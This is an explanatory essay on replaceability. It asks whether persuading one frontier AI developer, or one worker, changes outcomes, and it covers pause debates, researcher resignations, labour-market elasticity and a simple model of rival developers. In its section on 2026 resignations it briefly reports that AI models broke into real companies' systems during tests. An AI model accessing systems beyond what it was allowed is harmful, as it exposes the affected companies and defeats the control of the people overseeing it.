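# Replaceability and the effect of influencing one frontier AI developer

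## The argument that a competitor would take its place

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would bring about the same result if a given person or company did not. It underlies a common objection to persuading any single AI company to change its ways. The objection is that if the company holds back a model or turns down a contract, a competitor will soon supply the same thing, and the outcome will be about the same. Campaigners for restraint often hear this argument, and executives of AI companies also use it to explain why they build systems that they themselves describe as dangerous.

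### The companies and the people who press them

The argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Four stand out as of December 2026: Anthropic, under Dario Amodei; OpenAI, under Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs; and the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, formerly xAI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts them as the four biggest labs and reports that, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, all four men endorsed slower development. Meta also trains large models. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that these are closing the gap with the American leaders.

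Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories accept that no lab can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

Funders also have leverage because they can withhold money. In September 2017 Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, told its founders that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, as the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* show.

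Campaigners try to influence AI labs from outside. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Officials have taken different positions. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to outlaw the most advanced AI, while David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

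### Counterfactual impact, replaceability and lock-in

All these people want to know, or should want to know, their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. Christians for Impact's *Counterfactual Impact* gives the example of a volunteer whom a soup kitchen picks arbitrarily from a crowd of applicants. The volunteer's impact may be nil, because another applicant would have served the same meals.

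Replaceability is the usual reason why a person's counterfactual impact is smaller than their visible impact. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the counterfactual impact is fewer than a hundred lives saved. Replaceability comes in degrees, because the other surgeon might have been slower or less skilled, or might have left a post that nobody else then filled.

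Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse. For instance, a government that used AI to detect and crush all opposition might lock in its own rule.

Lock-in explains why people who care about the very long run are interested in whether anyone can steer a single company. The effects of most corporate decisions fade over decades, but a decision made just before some arrangement becomes hard to change might have lasting effects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain an advantage vast enough to neutralise everyone else's defences at little cost or risk. On that view, the aims and chain of command of one company could matter for a very long time. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman raised this concern in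 the same 2017 exchange, telling Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and that the structure under negotiation gave him a path to absolute control. *The three main doctrines* also describes a school of thought that expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. If that school is right, the choices of any one company matter much less.

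### Refraining and doing it differently

People may ask a developer not to train, release or sell a system, or to proceed with different safeguards, rules or aims. Anthropic provided an example of each in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model until at least January. Two months earlier, the company had committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's who check whether it keeps its safety promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presented that commitment as the first step of a plan that did not involve halting training. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described the question facing someone who enters the field as "not just *whether* to build AI, but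 also *how*".

When a company refrains from doing something, a rival can do it instead. But if a company adds safeguards and keeps selling its models, its customers use models with those safeguards whatever its rivals do. Replaceability can undo that kind of change only indirectly, through displacement, which is the company's loss of position to its rivals. This happens if the safeguards slow the company down, cost it money or lose it staff, so that it falls behind and business moves to developers without them.

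Many real proposals combine refraining with trying to change what others do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one lab stops its capability research, moves its staff to product work and to alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), and resumes training if nobody follows. The lab hopes its pause will change what others do, and resuming limits its loss if it doesn't.

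The essayist Scott Alexander had argued against a much less conditional position, which he named SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his full definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, SURA's supporters hold that a company worried about alignment must stop whether or not the race would go on without it, and they ask the same of worried employees and countries. They could accept that a competitor would take the company's place and still say the company should stop.

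### The four premises

Anyone who judges by results needs to know whether the competitor really would step in, and what would follow. Spelled out, the argument that persuading one developer changes little has four premises:

1. Rivals can do what the developer stops doing, soon enough that the delay matters little.
2. Those rivals would choose no better than the developer would have chosen unpersuaded.
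3. A developer that acts differently at a cost loses its position, so its better choices stop counting.
4. Its example does not improve its rivals' conduct.

Premise 1 is about a developer's lead, the time a rival needs to match its present capability. Leads may be short because knowledge spreads. An essay in Lawfare notes that Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017, after which OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Amodei's September essay applies the point to countries, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. The premise also includes a judgement about how much a delay is worth. Someone might agree that a rival would catch up within months and still think those months valuable if researchers used them to find a dangerous flaw.

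People who use the argument often believe a stronger version of premise 2, that the rivals would choose worse. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, predicts that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. A comment under the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly complains that a lone halt favours "the least responsible actors". If they are right, persuading a careful company to stop would do harm. But as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, each lab may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, although they cannot all be right about being more careful.

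The case for premise 3 is commercial. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train. He says its maker earns back much of the money in the few months before competing models arrive and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing about government limits on who may use new models, but a delay that one company imposed on itself would presumably hurt it more, since its rivals would keep selling. The premise depends on rivals having comparable models, because customers who cannot find an equally good model elsewhere have less reason to leave over a slow release or a strict safeguard.

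Premise 4 rules out imitation, in which rivals change their conduct because one developer changed first. The 2023 open letter seems to offer only indirect support for this premise. Tens of thousands of people signed it and no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow, but because no lab went first, nobody learned how the others would have responded. Amodei rejects the premise. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this view because his company rests on it. His evidence also concerns practices that help with hiring, which may be the easiest kind to spread.

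The argument uses its premises differently depending on whether a company is asked to refrain from something or to adopt better safeguards. Asking it to refrain is pointless only if rivals would soon do the same thing, no better, and without learning anything from its restraint. How much the restraint harms the company hardly matters. Asking for better safeguards is pointless only if the safeguards would make the company lose its place, its replacement would choose no better, and nobody would copy the safeguards in the meantime. A person can therefore consistently think that a lone pause is futile and that improving how the same company trains and tests its models is worth a great deal of effort.

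### One argument, two uses

Some AI developers argue that they may build the technology because others will build it anyway. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic makes the same argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. The company calls its work a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

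The other version of the argument is that persuading any one developer is pointless because others will build the technology anyway. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case in September 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Senator Richard Blumenthal had told an earlier hearing that a pause was not going to happen. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, attributes his remark to a belief in technological inevitability. It adds that this belief makes a legislator's job easier, since nobody has to solve the problems that come with an unstoppable force.

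The two versions are less compatible than they seem. A builder who says "better us than them" accepts that powerful AI is coming but insists that it matters who makes it. If so, developers differ in important ways, and persuading one of them to behave better could matter too. A company can resist this conclusion by arguing that any further caution would make it lose its place at the frontier, but it then needs to give its critics some evidence of how much caution would set it back. Critics who say that a company's departure would make the world safer also need some account of what its rivals would do next.

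Writers also disagree about whether the builders' version of the argument excuses anything. Alexander wants the most safety-minded companies to keep as long a lead as they can and spend it on safety at the end, if a general pause proves unattainable. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is the same plan as openly nationalist racing, because any side can call itself the good guys and accelerate. Alexander answers that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally just because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead uses the case of a citizens' militia that plots to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and asks whether the government should reward it. Both analogies are about what a company may do, which is separate from how much difference it makes, since a fully replaceable developer could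 still do wrong and a very influential one could do nothing wrong.

The rivals are companies and governments that can make the same argument. Each can truthfully say that the others will carry on, partly because the others are saying so too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that countries have no urgent need to race if other actors, such as China, are not planning to build AGI rapidly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward. Whether rivals would carry on depends on their chips, money and intentions, and the answer may change from year to year. The other premises are also factual claims, so each needs testing on its own evidence, beginning with how soon a rival catches up.

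## Replaceability in debates about career choice

The fullest discussion of replaceability concerns individual workers rather than companies. In the early 2010s, effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, asked whether a graduate who goes to work for a charity, a bank or an oil company changes anything if someone else would gladly have taken the job. Some of their first answers made replaceability look almost decisive. Within a few years, several of them, including people who had done a lot to spread the idea, thought it mattered much less than they had suggested.

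### A chain of replacements

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote his master's thesis on the problem. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) sets out what he called the Simple Analysis, according to which the consequences of taking a job are the difference between what you would do in it and what your replacement would do. Kaufman's blog post *Replaceability* (2012) puts rough numbers on the surgeon example. If she performs two life-saving operations a week and retires at 47 instead of 70, she leaves about 2,000 operations to others. Her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and the patients still survive.

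Todd objects that the Simple Analysis ignores where the new surgeon comes from. She may leave a post at another hospital, which then hires from a third, and so on. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect. Suppose the chain ends at a rural clinic that never fills its vacancy. The retirement then leads to deaths, but at the clinic rather than at the retired surgeon's hospital. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects at every step of the chain. That seems right in principle, but in practice most of the steps can't be observed.

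Todd nevertheless defended the Dominance Thesis, which holds that the consequences worked out in this way usually settle which career is ethically preferable. He thought that large enough consequences often outweigh both moral rules that forbid some acts whatever their results and the bad signal that a person may send by taking a harmful job.

### MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs

The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, took the idea further in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who can either work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two-thirds of it. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turns hers down, the charity will hire someone else. If she would save ten lives a week and the other doctor nine, her taking the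 job saves one extra life a week. Somebody else would take the well-paid job if she didn't, but that person would probably give very little to charity, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are additional.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. He supposes that the donations would pay for two charity workers, that each would work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two in this estimate. The largest factor, ten, comes from the donor's freedom to choose a better charity.

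The more contested part of the paper extends the argument to jobs that many people consider wrong, such as engineering for an oil company, working in the arms industry or speculating in wheat, though MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man or a drug dealer. He argues that if Sophie refused the oil job, the company would hire another engineer, who would probably care less than she does about emissions. In his view, her taking the job does not make anyone suffer more from climate change, and it benefits the people her donations reach.

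Other jobs change who gets hurt. A wheat trader, for example, harms different poor people than another trader would have. MacAskill thinks taking such a job can still be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and the trader either does less damage than her replacement would have or donates enough to far outweigh the harm. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

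Schindler's example supports taking a bad job in order to do it differently more than it supports doing the job just as a replacement would, because much of what we admire in him is the difference between his factories and the ones another manager would have run. The oil engineer who does ordinary work can justify her job only by her donations. Her justification also assumes that the company would have filled the post without her. If it would have gone short of an engineer, her work adds to emissions. MacAskill remarks in a footnote that the facts about replacement can be much more complicated than in his examples, and sets the matter aside.

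### George the chemist

MacAskill also considers an objection from integrity, the idea that people should act in line with their deepest moral commitments. He discusses a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them. He learns that if he turns it down, someone else will take it and pursue the work with far greater zeal. Williams held that George still has a strong ethical reason to refuse.

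The objection from harm does not apply in this case. Everyone the weapons might injure is safer if George takes the job, because he will make fewer of them. If he ought to refuse, it must be for another reason, which for Williams is that the work would go against what George most cares about.

MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but argues that most people are not in George's position. He thinks many graduates have no deep commitment against finance or oil, and others have one but mistake what it requires. Concern for the climate may make a campaigner unwilling to work for an oil company, but if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her pay, taking it would honour her commitment. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

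But this reply seems to work against George as well. If he opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, he should take the job and do it slowly, and his reluctance is the same mistake as the campaigner's. Williams's verdict holds only if George's commitment is partly about what he himself makes. Many people have commitments of that kind. Facts about who would replace them can't show that they are mistaken, because their commitments aren't claims about how many weapons there would be. But they have to accept that more weapons may exist because they refused.

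George also has unusually good information, because somebody has told him who will take the job if he declines and how that person will behave. A real applicant has to guess, often relying on a recruiter who wants him to accept, and also has to predict his own conduct. MacAskill discusses the risk that people in lucrative jobs will burn out or gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that donors guard against this by announcing their plans publicly or signing a deed that binds them to give. A deed can specify a donation, but it is hard to see how one could keep George working slowly.

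### How much of a withdrawal others make up

The early examples assume that when one person refuses a job, exactly one other person takes it. In *Replaceability*, Paul Christiano (2013), who later became a well-known AI alignment researcher, pointed out that an extra applicant slightly lowers the wage for a job, which leads employers to hire slightly more people. A refusal has the opposite effect. He thought that people in most industries move easily between jobs, so that one person's choice barely changes the total amount of any kind of work.

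Christiano then considered what happens when the displaced workers take other jobs and displace others in turn, until the effect of the original decision is spread thinly across the whole economy. The end result is a small change in what workers as a group will do for money. If one more person demands extra pay to do harmful work, that work becomes very slightly more expensive, and employers buy very slightly less of it. He said he was uncertain and hoped that someone who knew more economics would check his reasoning.

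The size of the effect depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which the amount of work people offer rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, Ed, here taken as a positive number, is the percentage by which the amount of work employers want falls when pay rises by 1%.

Suppose that a market employs Q people and that x of them withdraw. Employers compete for those who remain, so pay rises by some small fraction r. The rise draws in Es × r × Q other people, and it leads employers to give up Ed × r × Q posts. Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the abandoned posts together account for everyone who left:

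x = (Es × r × Q) + (Ed × r × Q)

The newcomers' share of x is the share of the withdrawal that others replace. Since r × Q appears in every term, it cancels:

share replaced = Es / (Es + Ed)

share lost for good = Ed / (Es + Ed)

If the elasticity of labor supply (Es) is 2 and the elasticity of labor demand (Ed) is 0.5, others replace 2 / 2.5, or 80%, of the work that people withdraw, and the other 20% goes undone. In a market of 1,000 engineers, one resignation would raise pay by 0.04%, which would bring in 0.8 of an engineer and lead employers to cut 0.2 of a post.

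*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 2014), a study for 80,000 Hours, explains why figures such as 0.8 of an engineer or a 0.04% change in pay make sense as averages, even though no employer hires a fraction of a person and most will not notice so small a change in pay. Employers ignore small changes until enough of them build up to make a new decision worthwhile. Most resignations therefore have no effect on hiring, but an occasional one leads an employer to give up a post. If a thousand resignations together change the market, each one has, on average, a thousandth of the effect.

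O'Keeffe-O'Donovan estimated how many jobs one extra worker adds in each of several kinds of market. The estimates vary widely, but all fall between zero and one.

| Kind of work | Jobs that one extra worker adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of training places, such as medicine in the UK | About 0 | The cap sets the number, whoever applies |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers move easily to other industries when pay dips |
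| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers want this work in particular and tend to stay |
| Highly specialised posts | Close to 1 | Employers cannot find enough suitable people |

These are reasoned guesses, because economists have measured few of the elasticities. One study put the elasticity of nurses' labor supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, but later researchers estimated it at 0.1. If Ed were 0.5, others would replace 72% to 88% of a withdrawal under the first estimate and 17% under the second. These estimates are for one hospital rather than the whole profession, so they only illustrate how much the answer can vary.

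The last row of the table draws partly on Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Kuhn observed that some firms have no fixed number of posts to fill. He wrote that the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find, a practice he calls threshold hiring. Joining such a firm adds one employee without displacing another candidate, so in the formula Ed is infinite and the share that others replace is zero. Kuhn added that hiring decisions are so opaque that an outsider can rarely work out what a firm would have done otherwise. He concluded that people should not use replaceability as a general answer to worries about harmful work.

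A comment under the post, signed "Paul" and evidently by Christiano, accepted that people misuse the argument but disputed the point about thresholds. He argued that a firm will probably raise its hiring standard when good applicants are plentiful and lower it when they are scarce, which over time brings back much of the replacement that Kuhn had ruled out. He also objected that when hiring is opaque, nobody has reason to assume that each recruit adds one full job. With no better information, he would start from the ordinary economic estimate. The two men disagreed about what fraction of a job each recruit adds, and neither defended the claim that a worker has no direct effect.

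### Todd's retreat

Todd had joined the same discussion to say that 80,000 Hours had never told anyone that the direct effect of a harmful career is zero. He estimated that one extra worker creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, which he thought too large an effect to ignore. Writing for 80,000 Hours in 2015, he apologised and admitted that in its early days the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

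Todd described two misuses of replaceability. Some people considering a harmful job ignored the harm because somebody else would have done it anyway. Others considering a valuable job at a nonprofit ignored the good they would do there for the same reason. Replaceability shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and someone whose effect is half as large as it looks can still do a lot of harm. Todd gave several reasons to think that the remaining effect is often substantial. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. Whoever would otherwise have taken the job is free to do something useful elsewhere. He worried that the simple version of the argument had discouraged people from joining valuable organisations, including his own.

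Todd added that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment earlier. MacAskill had left hit men out of his argument, partly because the moral reasons against that career are so strong. Todd's use of the example suggests that those reasons still apply when the harm is less direct, although they may be weaker.

Companies that excuse dangerous work and campaigners who give up on restraining it can each make one of the mistakes Todd describes. Both would have to show that rivals would replace nearly all of the effect, a much stronger claim than that rivals would replace some of it.

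### Leaving and staying in 2026

The AI safety movement, where effective altruists have been prominent, helped create Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the two. By then the old question about careers had become a public dispute over whether people who fear AI should work at the companies that build it.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He was gloomier in a TIME interview, *He Helped Build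 Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), where he said that colleagues who stayed had accepted that the race would happen and wanted to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

These are different reasons to stay. An employee who thinks no rival is as responsible as their own company believes it matters a great deal which company wins, and so has a motive to help theirs win. A fatalist thinks the race will continue whatever anyone does and may not care much who is ahead. Replaceability supports the fatalist's reasoning more directly, because the other employee's reasoning assumes that one company can't adequately replace another.

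Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) a few days after Coxon's account and about two weeks after leaving the team. He writes that many safety researchers feel they must either stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. This is nearly George's choice. Benton resolved it by moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thinks governments will not restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is going, and he wants to help make its pace visible.

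Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked the researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, to leave frontier AI companies if they prioritize safety (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that each company must win the race because only it will behave morally, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

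Bengio is also recruiting, so he has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time and people. That shortage matters to the calculation because a researcher who moves from Anthropic to LawZero changes both organisations. If Anthropic can hire a good substitute and LawZero cannot, the move might do a lot of good even though it affects Anthropic little. The result would be quite different if the researcher joined another frontier developer or stopped working.

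The case for staying depends on who would be left. If the most worried employees go, their replacements may be nearly as skilled but less concerned about the risks, and the companies may then disclose less about their failures and resist regulation more. One departure can hardly do that, but Bengio is asking a whole group to go, and the group's effect is not simply one person's effect multiplied. The first few leavers may have close substitutes. After several hundred departures, the companies would have run out of applicants who share the leavers' skills and worries, so the work would slow down more and the remaining staff would be less cautious. The slowdown favours leaving and the loss of caution favours staying, and both grow as more people leave. Dividing credit for the joint result among the leavers is a further problem, which methods such as Shapley values try to solve.

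An employee who leaves can also warn the public, and the company cannot undo that warning by hiring a replacement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made him easier to believe because he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's products. Timing also mattered, and a Fortune (2026) article on why the post spread so widely compared it with earlier warnings. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit in May 2023, there was no meaningful public backlash against AI, whereas by the spring of 2026 a majority of Americans opposed new data centres.

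Five days after Coxon's post, the heads of the four leading American developers endorsed slower development. His post was probably not the only cause, since employees had petitioned for a slowdown in July and AI models had recently broken into the systems of real companies during tests. Some people also spoke up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and his colleague Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while keeping their jobs.

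80,000 Hours, where much of this thinking began, sums up its advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) as "it's complicated". It favours some jobs in safety research, security and governance, and advises people to avoid most others unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also rejects replaceability as an excuse for doing harmful work. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next applicant, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so hiring one more person probably increases the total work done. And if you believe that the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it, even if someone else will.

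In *What should you do next?*, a newer page for people already at these companies, 80,000 Hours tells them that they have rare influence that may disappear soon. Its examples of people who used such influence include current OpenAI employees, who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. People hired in their place would probably not have done the same.

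### Researchers, engineers and executives

Jobs at a frontier developer differ in how easily the company can fill them, how well the next person would do the work, and how different that person's decisions would be. A capabilities engineer, who makes models more powerful, is easy to replace in the last respect because the next engineer would pursue much the same goal. It is less certain that the company could fill the job, because if companies are already hiring nearly everyone who is good enough, a resignation leaves them short-handed. Still, the loss is small compared with the whole field. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours compares one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021.

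The elasticity formula can mislead here because it measures jobs rather than research progress. When engineers become more expensive, a company may spend more on computers and automated research instead. Its demand for labour is then elastic, so the formula implies that few people replace an engineer who leaves, yet the research may continue at almost the same speed. The number of engineers is therefore only a rough guide to whether resigning slows AI development.

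Safety researchers probably differ more from the people who would replace them. 80,000 Hours considers these roles very hard to fill, since they may need years of experience and a thorough understanding of the risks. Many people also want the work for its own sake, as charity workers do, so higher pay may not attract many more. Some of the work also calls for judgement on which careful people disagree. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Someone else in that job might well produce a different character.

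Being hard to replace is good only if the work does good, and critics doubt that safety research at frontier developers does. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who plan to do only safety research at these companies misunderstand what the companies reward. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began as a way to make them easier to control, arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful. If the critics are right, a gifted safety researcher could do harm that nobody else would have done.

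A company whose chief executive resigns will appoint another, so nearly all of an executive's counterfactual impact depends on how different the successor's decisions would be. Bengio notes that shareholders, the need for profit and the AI race constrain chief executives, which narrows the difference.

But an executive can also try to change the constraints. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res 2026) says he is unsure whether being safer than the competition justifies building a technology that threatens everyone. He is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances. An engineer who says that the race will go on regardless is usually describing something outside their control, but a chief executive runs one of the handful of companies in the race and can call the other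 chief executives.

### From workers to companies

The economics of replaceability works best for small changes in large markets. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan could treat supply and demand as straight lines because one worker moves the market so little. There are only four leading American developers, and losing one would be far too large a change for that approximation. Chips might run short, or investors might rethink the whole industry. The adviser who compared one researcher with 6,000 conference authors noted that the reasoning does not apply to big actors such as significant labs or funders.

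Companies also respond to each other directly. An engineer's resignation affects other engineers only through a tiny change in pay, and they may never hear of the person who left. Frontier developers, however, follow each other's releases and announcements closely and plan around what they expect their rivals to do next. If one slows down, another might slow down too or might rush to take its customers, and a market-wide elasticity does not distinguish between these reactions.

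Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, made a related criticism in an open letter in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He argues that the company's belief that only it will take the right precautions gives it a reason to stay ahead, and that this has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. If he is right, the race might have been slower without Anthropic, even if a less careful company had taken its place.

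Finally, the simple labour-market model treats workers as interchangeable, and MacAskill's replacement doctor has the same purpose as Sophie and is only a little less good at it. AI developers differ in their aims and in what they will accept in pursuing them, so a rival could match a company's models exactly and still use them quite differently. A developer that closes could also make its rivals stronger by leaving its staff, chips and customers available to them, whereas a doctor who retires takes her labour out of the market. A developer that stays in business but trains more slowly can keep its staff and chips, and perhaps most of its customers.

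## Calculating the effect of changing one developer

Market-wide elasticities are little help in predicting what a handful of companies will do, so it is better to estimate separately what each company would do if one of them changed. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses. Writing them down makes it easier to see which ones people disagree about.

### Would it have changed anyway, and would it matter?

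Suppose a campaigner spends a year urging an AI company to let outsiders test its models before release, and the company agrees. The campaign's effect depends on whether the company would have agreed anyway, and on whether its agreement changed what happened in the world. Replaceability can reduce the effect in both ways. An employee or a large customer might have won the same concession without the campaign, or a rival might release an untested model that causes all the harm the testing was meant to prevent.

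Multiplying the answers to these two questions gives the campaigner's expected impact, s × E, where s is the amount by which the campaigner raised the probability that the company changes and E is the difference that the change makes to the world. If the company had a 60% chance of accepting outside tests without the campaign and an 80% chance with it, s is 0.2 and the expected impact is a fifth of E. If either number is close to zero, so is the product. A very influential company is therefore a poor target if it was about to change anyway, and so is a company that only this campaigner could have moved but whose rivals will undo the change.

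People can easily talk past each other here. If one person says that nobody else could have got the chief executive to listen, and another replies that a competitor will do it anyway, both may be right, because the first claim is about s and the second is about E.

Campaigners often bring forward a change that would have happened later, in which case they can count only its effects during the months in between. The multiplication is also exact only if the change has the same effect whoever brings it about. A company that gives in to a public boycott might frighten its rivals into changing too, whereas a private conversation with its chief executive would not. E can also be negative, in which case a more persuasive campaigner does more harm. Whether E is negative depends mainly on what the rivals do.

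### A model of one developer among rivals

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. In this model, an important outcome depends on the choices of a single company, the decisive developer. It might be the first company to build a system that does AI research better than people can, so that how it trains and controls that system determines the outcome for everyone else. Nobody knows beforehand which company this will be. Developer A is decisive with probability q, and otherwise one of its rivals is.

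The outcome has a value between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the probability that things go well. It is a if A is decisive and r if a rival is. Before anyone persuades A of anything, the expected value is

qa + (1 − q)r

Now somebody persuades A to take more care, which raises the value of the outcome under A by an amount D. The extra care may slow A down, and this lowers its probability of being decisive by d. The rivals may copy some of what A does, and this raises the value of the outcome under them by m. The expected value is now

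(q − d)(a + D) + (1 − q + d)(r + m)

Subtracting the old value from the new one gives the effect of persuading A, which is the E of the campaigner's calculation:

change = (q − d)D − d(a − r) + (1 − q + d)m

The term (q − d)D is the benefit of A's better conduct, which counts only if A remains the decisive developer despite any resulting disadvantage. The term d(a − r) is the expected loss from displacement, since with probability d a rival makes the choice that A would have made, and the world loses the difference a − r. The last term is the benefit of imitation, which matters when a rival is decisive.

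The replaceability argument's premises are claims about these quantities. Premise 1, that rivals can soon do whatever A stops doing, is built into the model, because either A or a rival is always decisive. Premise 2 is that r is no greater than a, since the rivals would choose no better than A. Premise 3 is that d is large, perhaps as large as q, and premise 4 is that m is zero. If all four hold and A loses its whole chance of being decisive, the change is −q(a − r), which is zero if the rivals are exactly as good as A and negative if they are worse. So someone who accepts every premise in its strongest form should think that persuading A does no good and may do harm.

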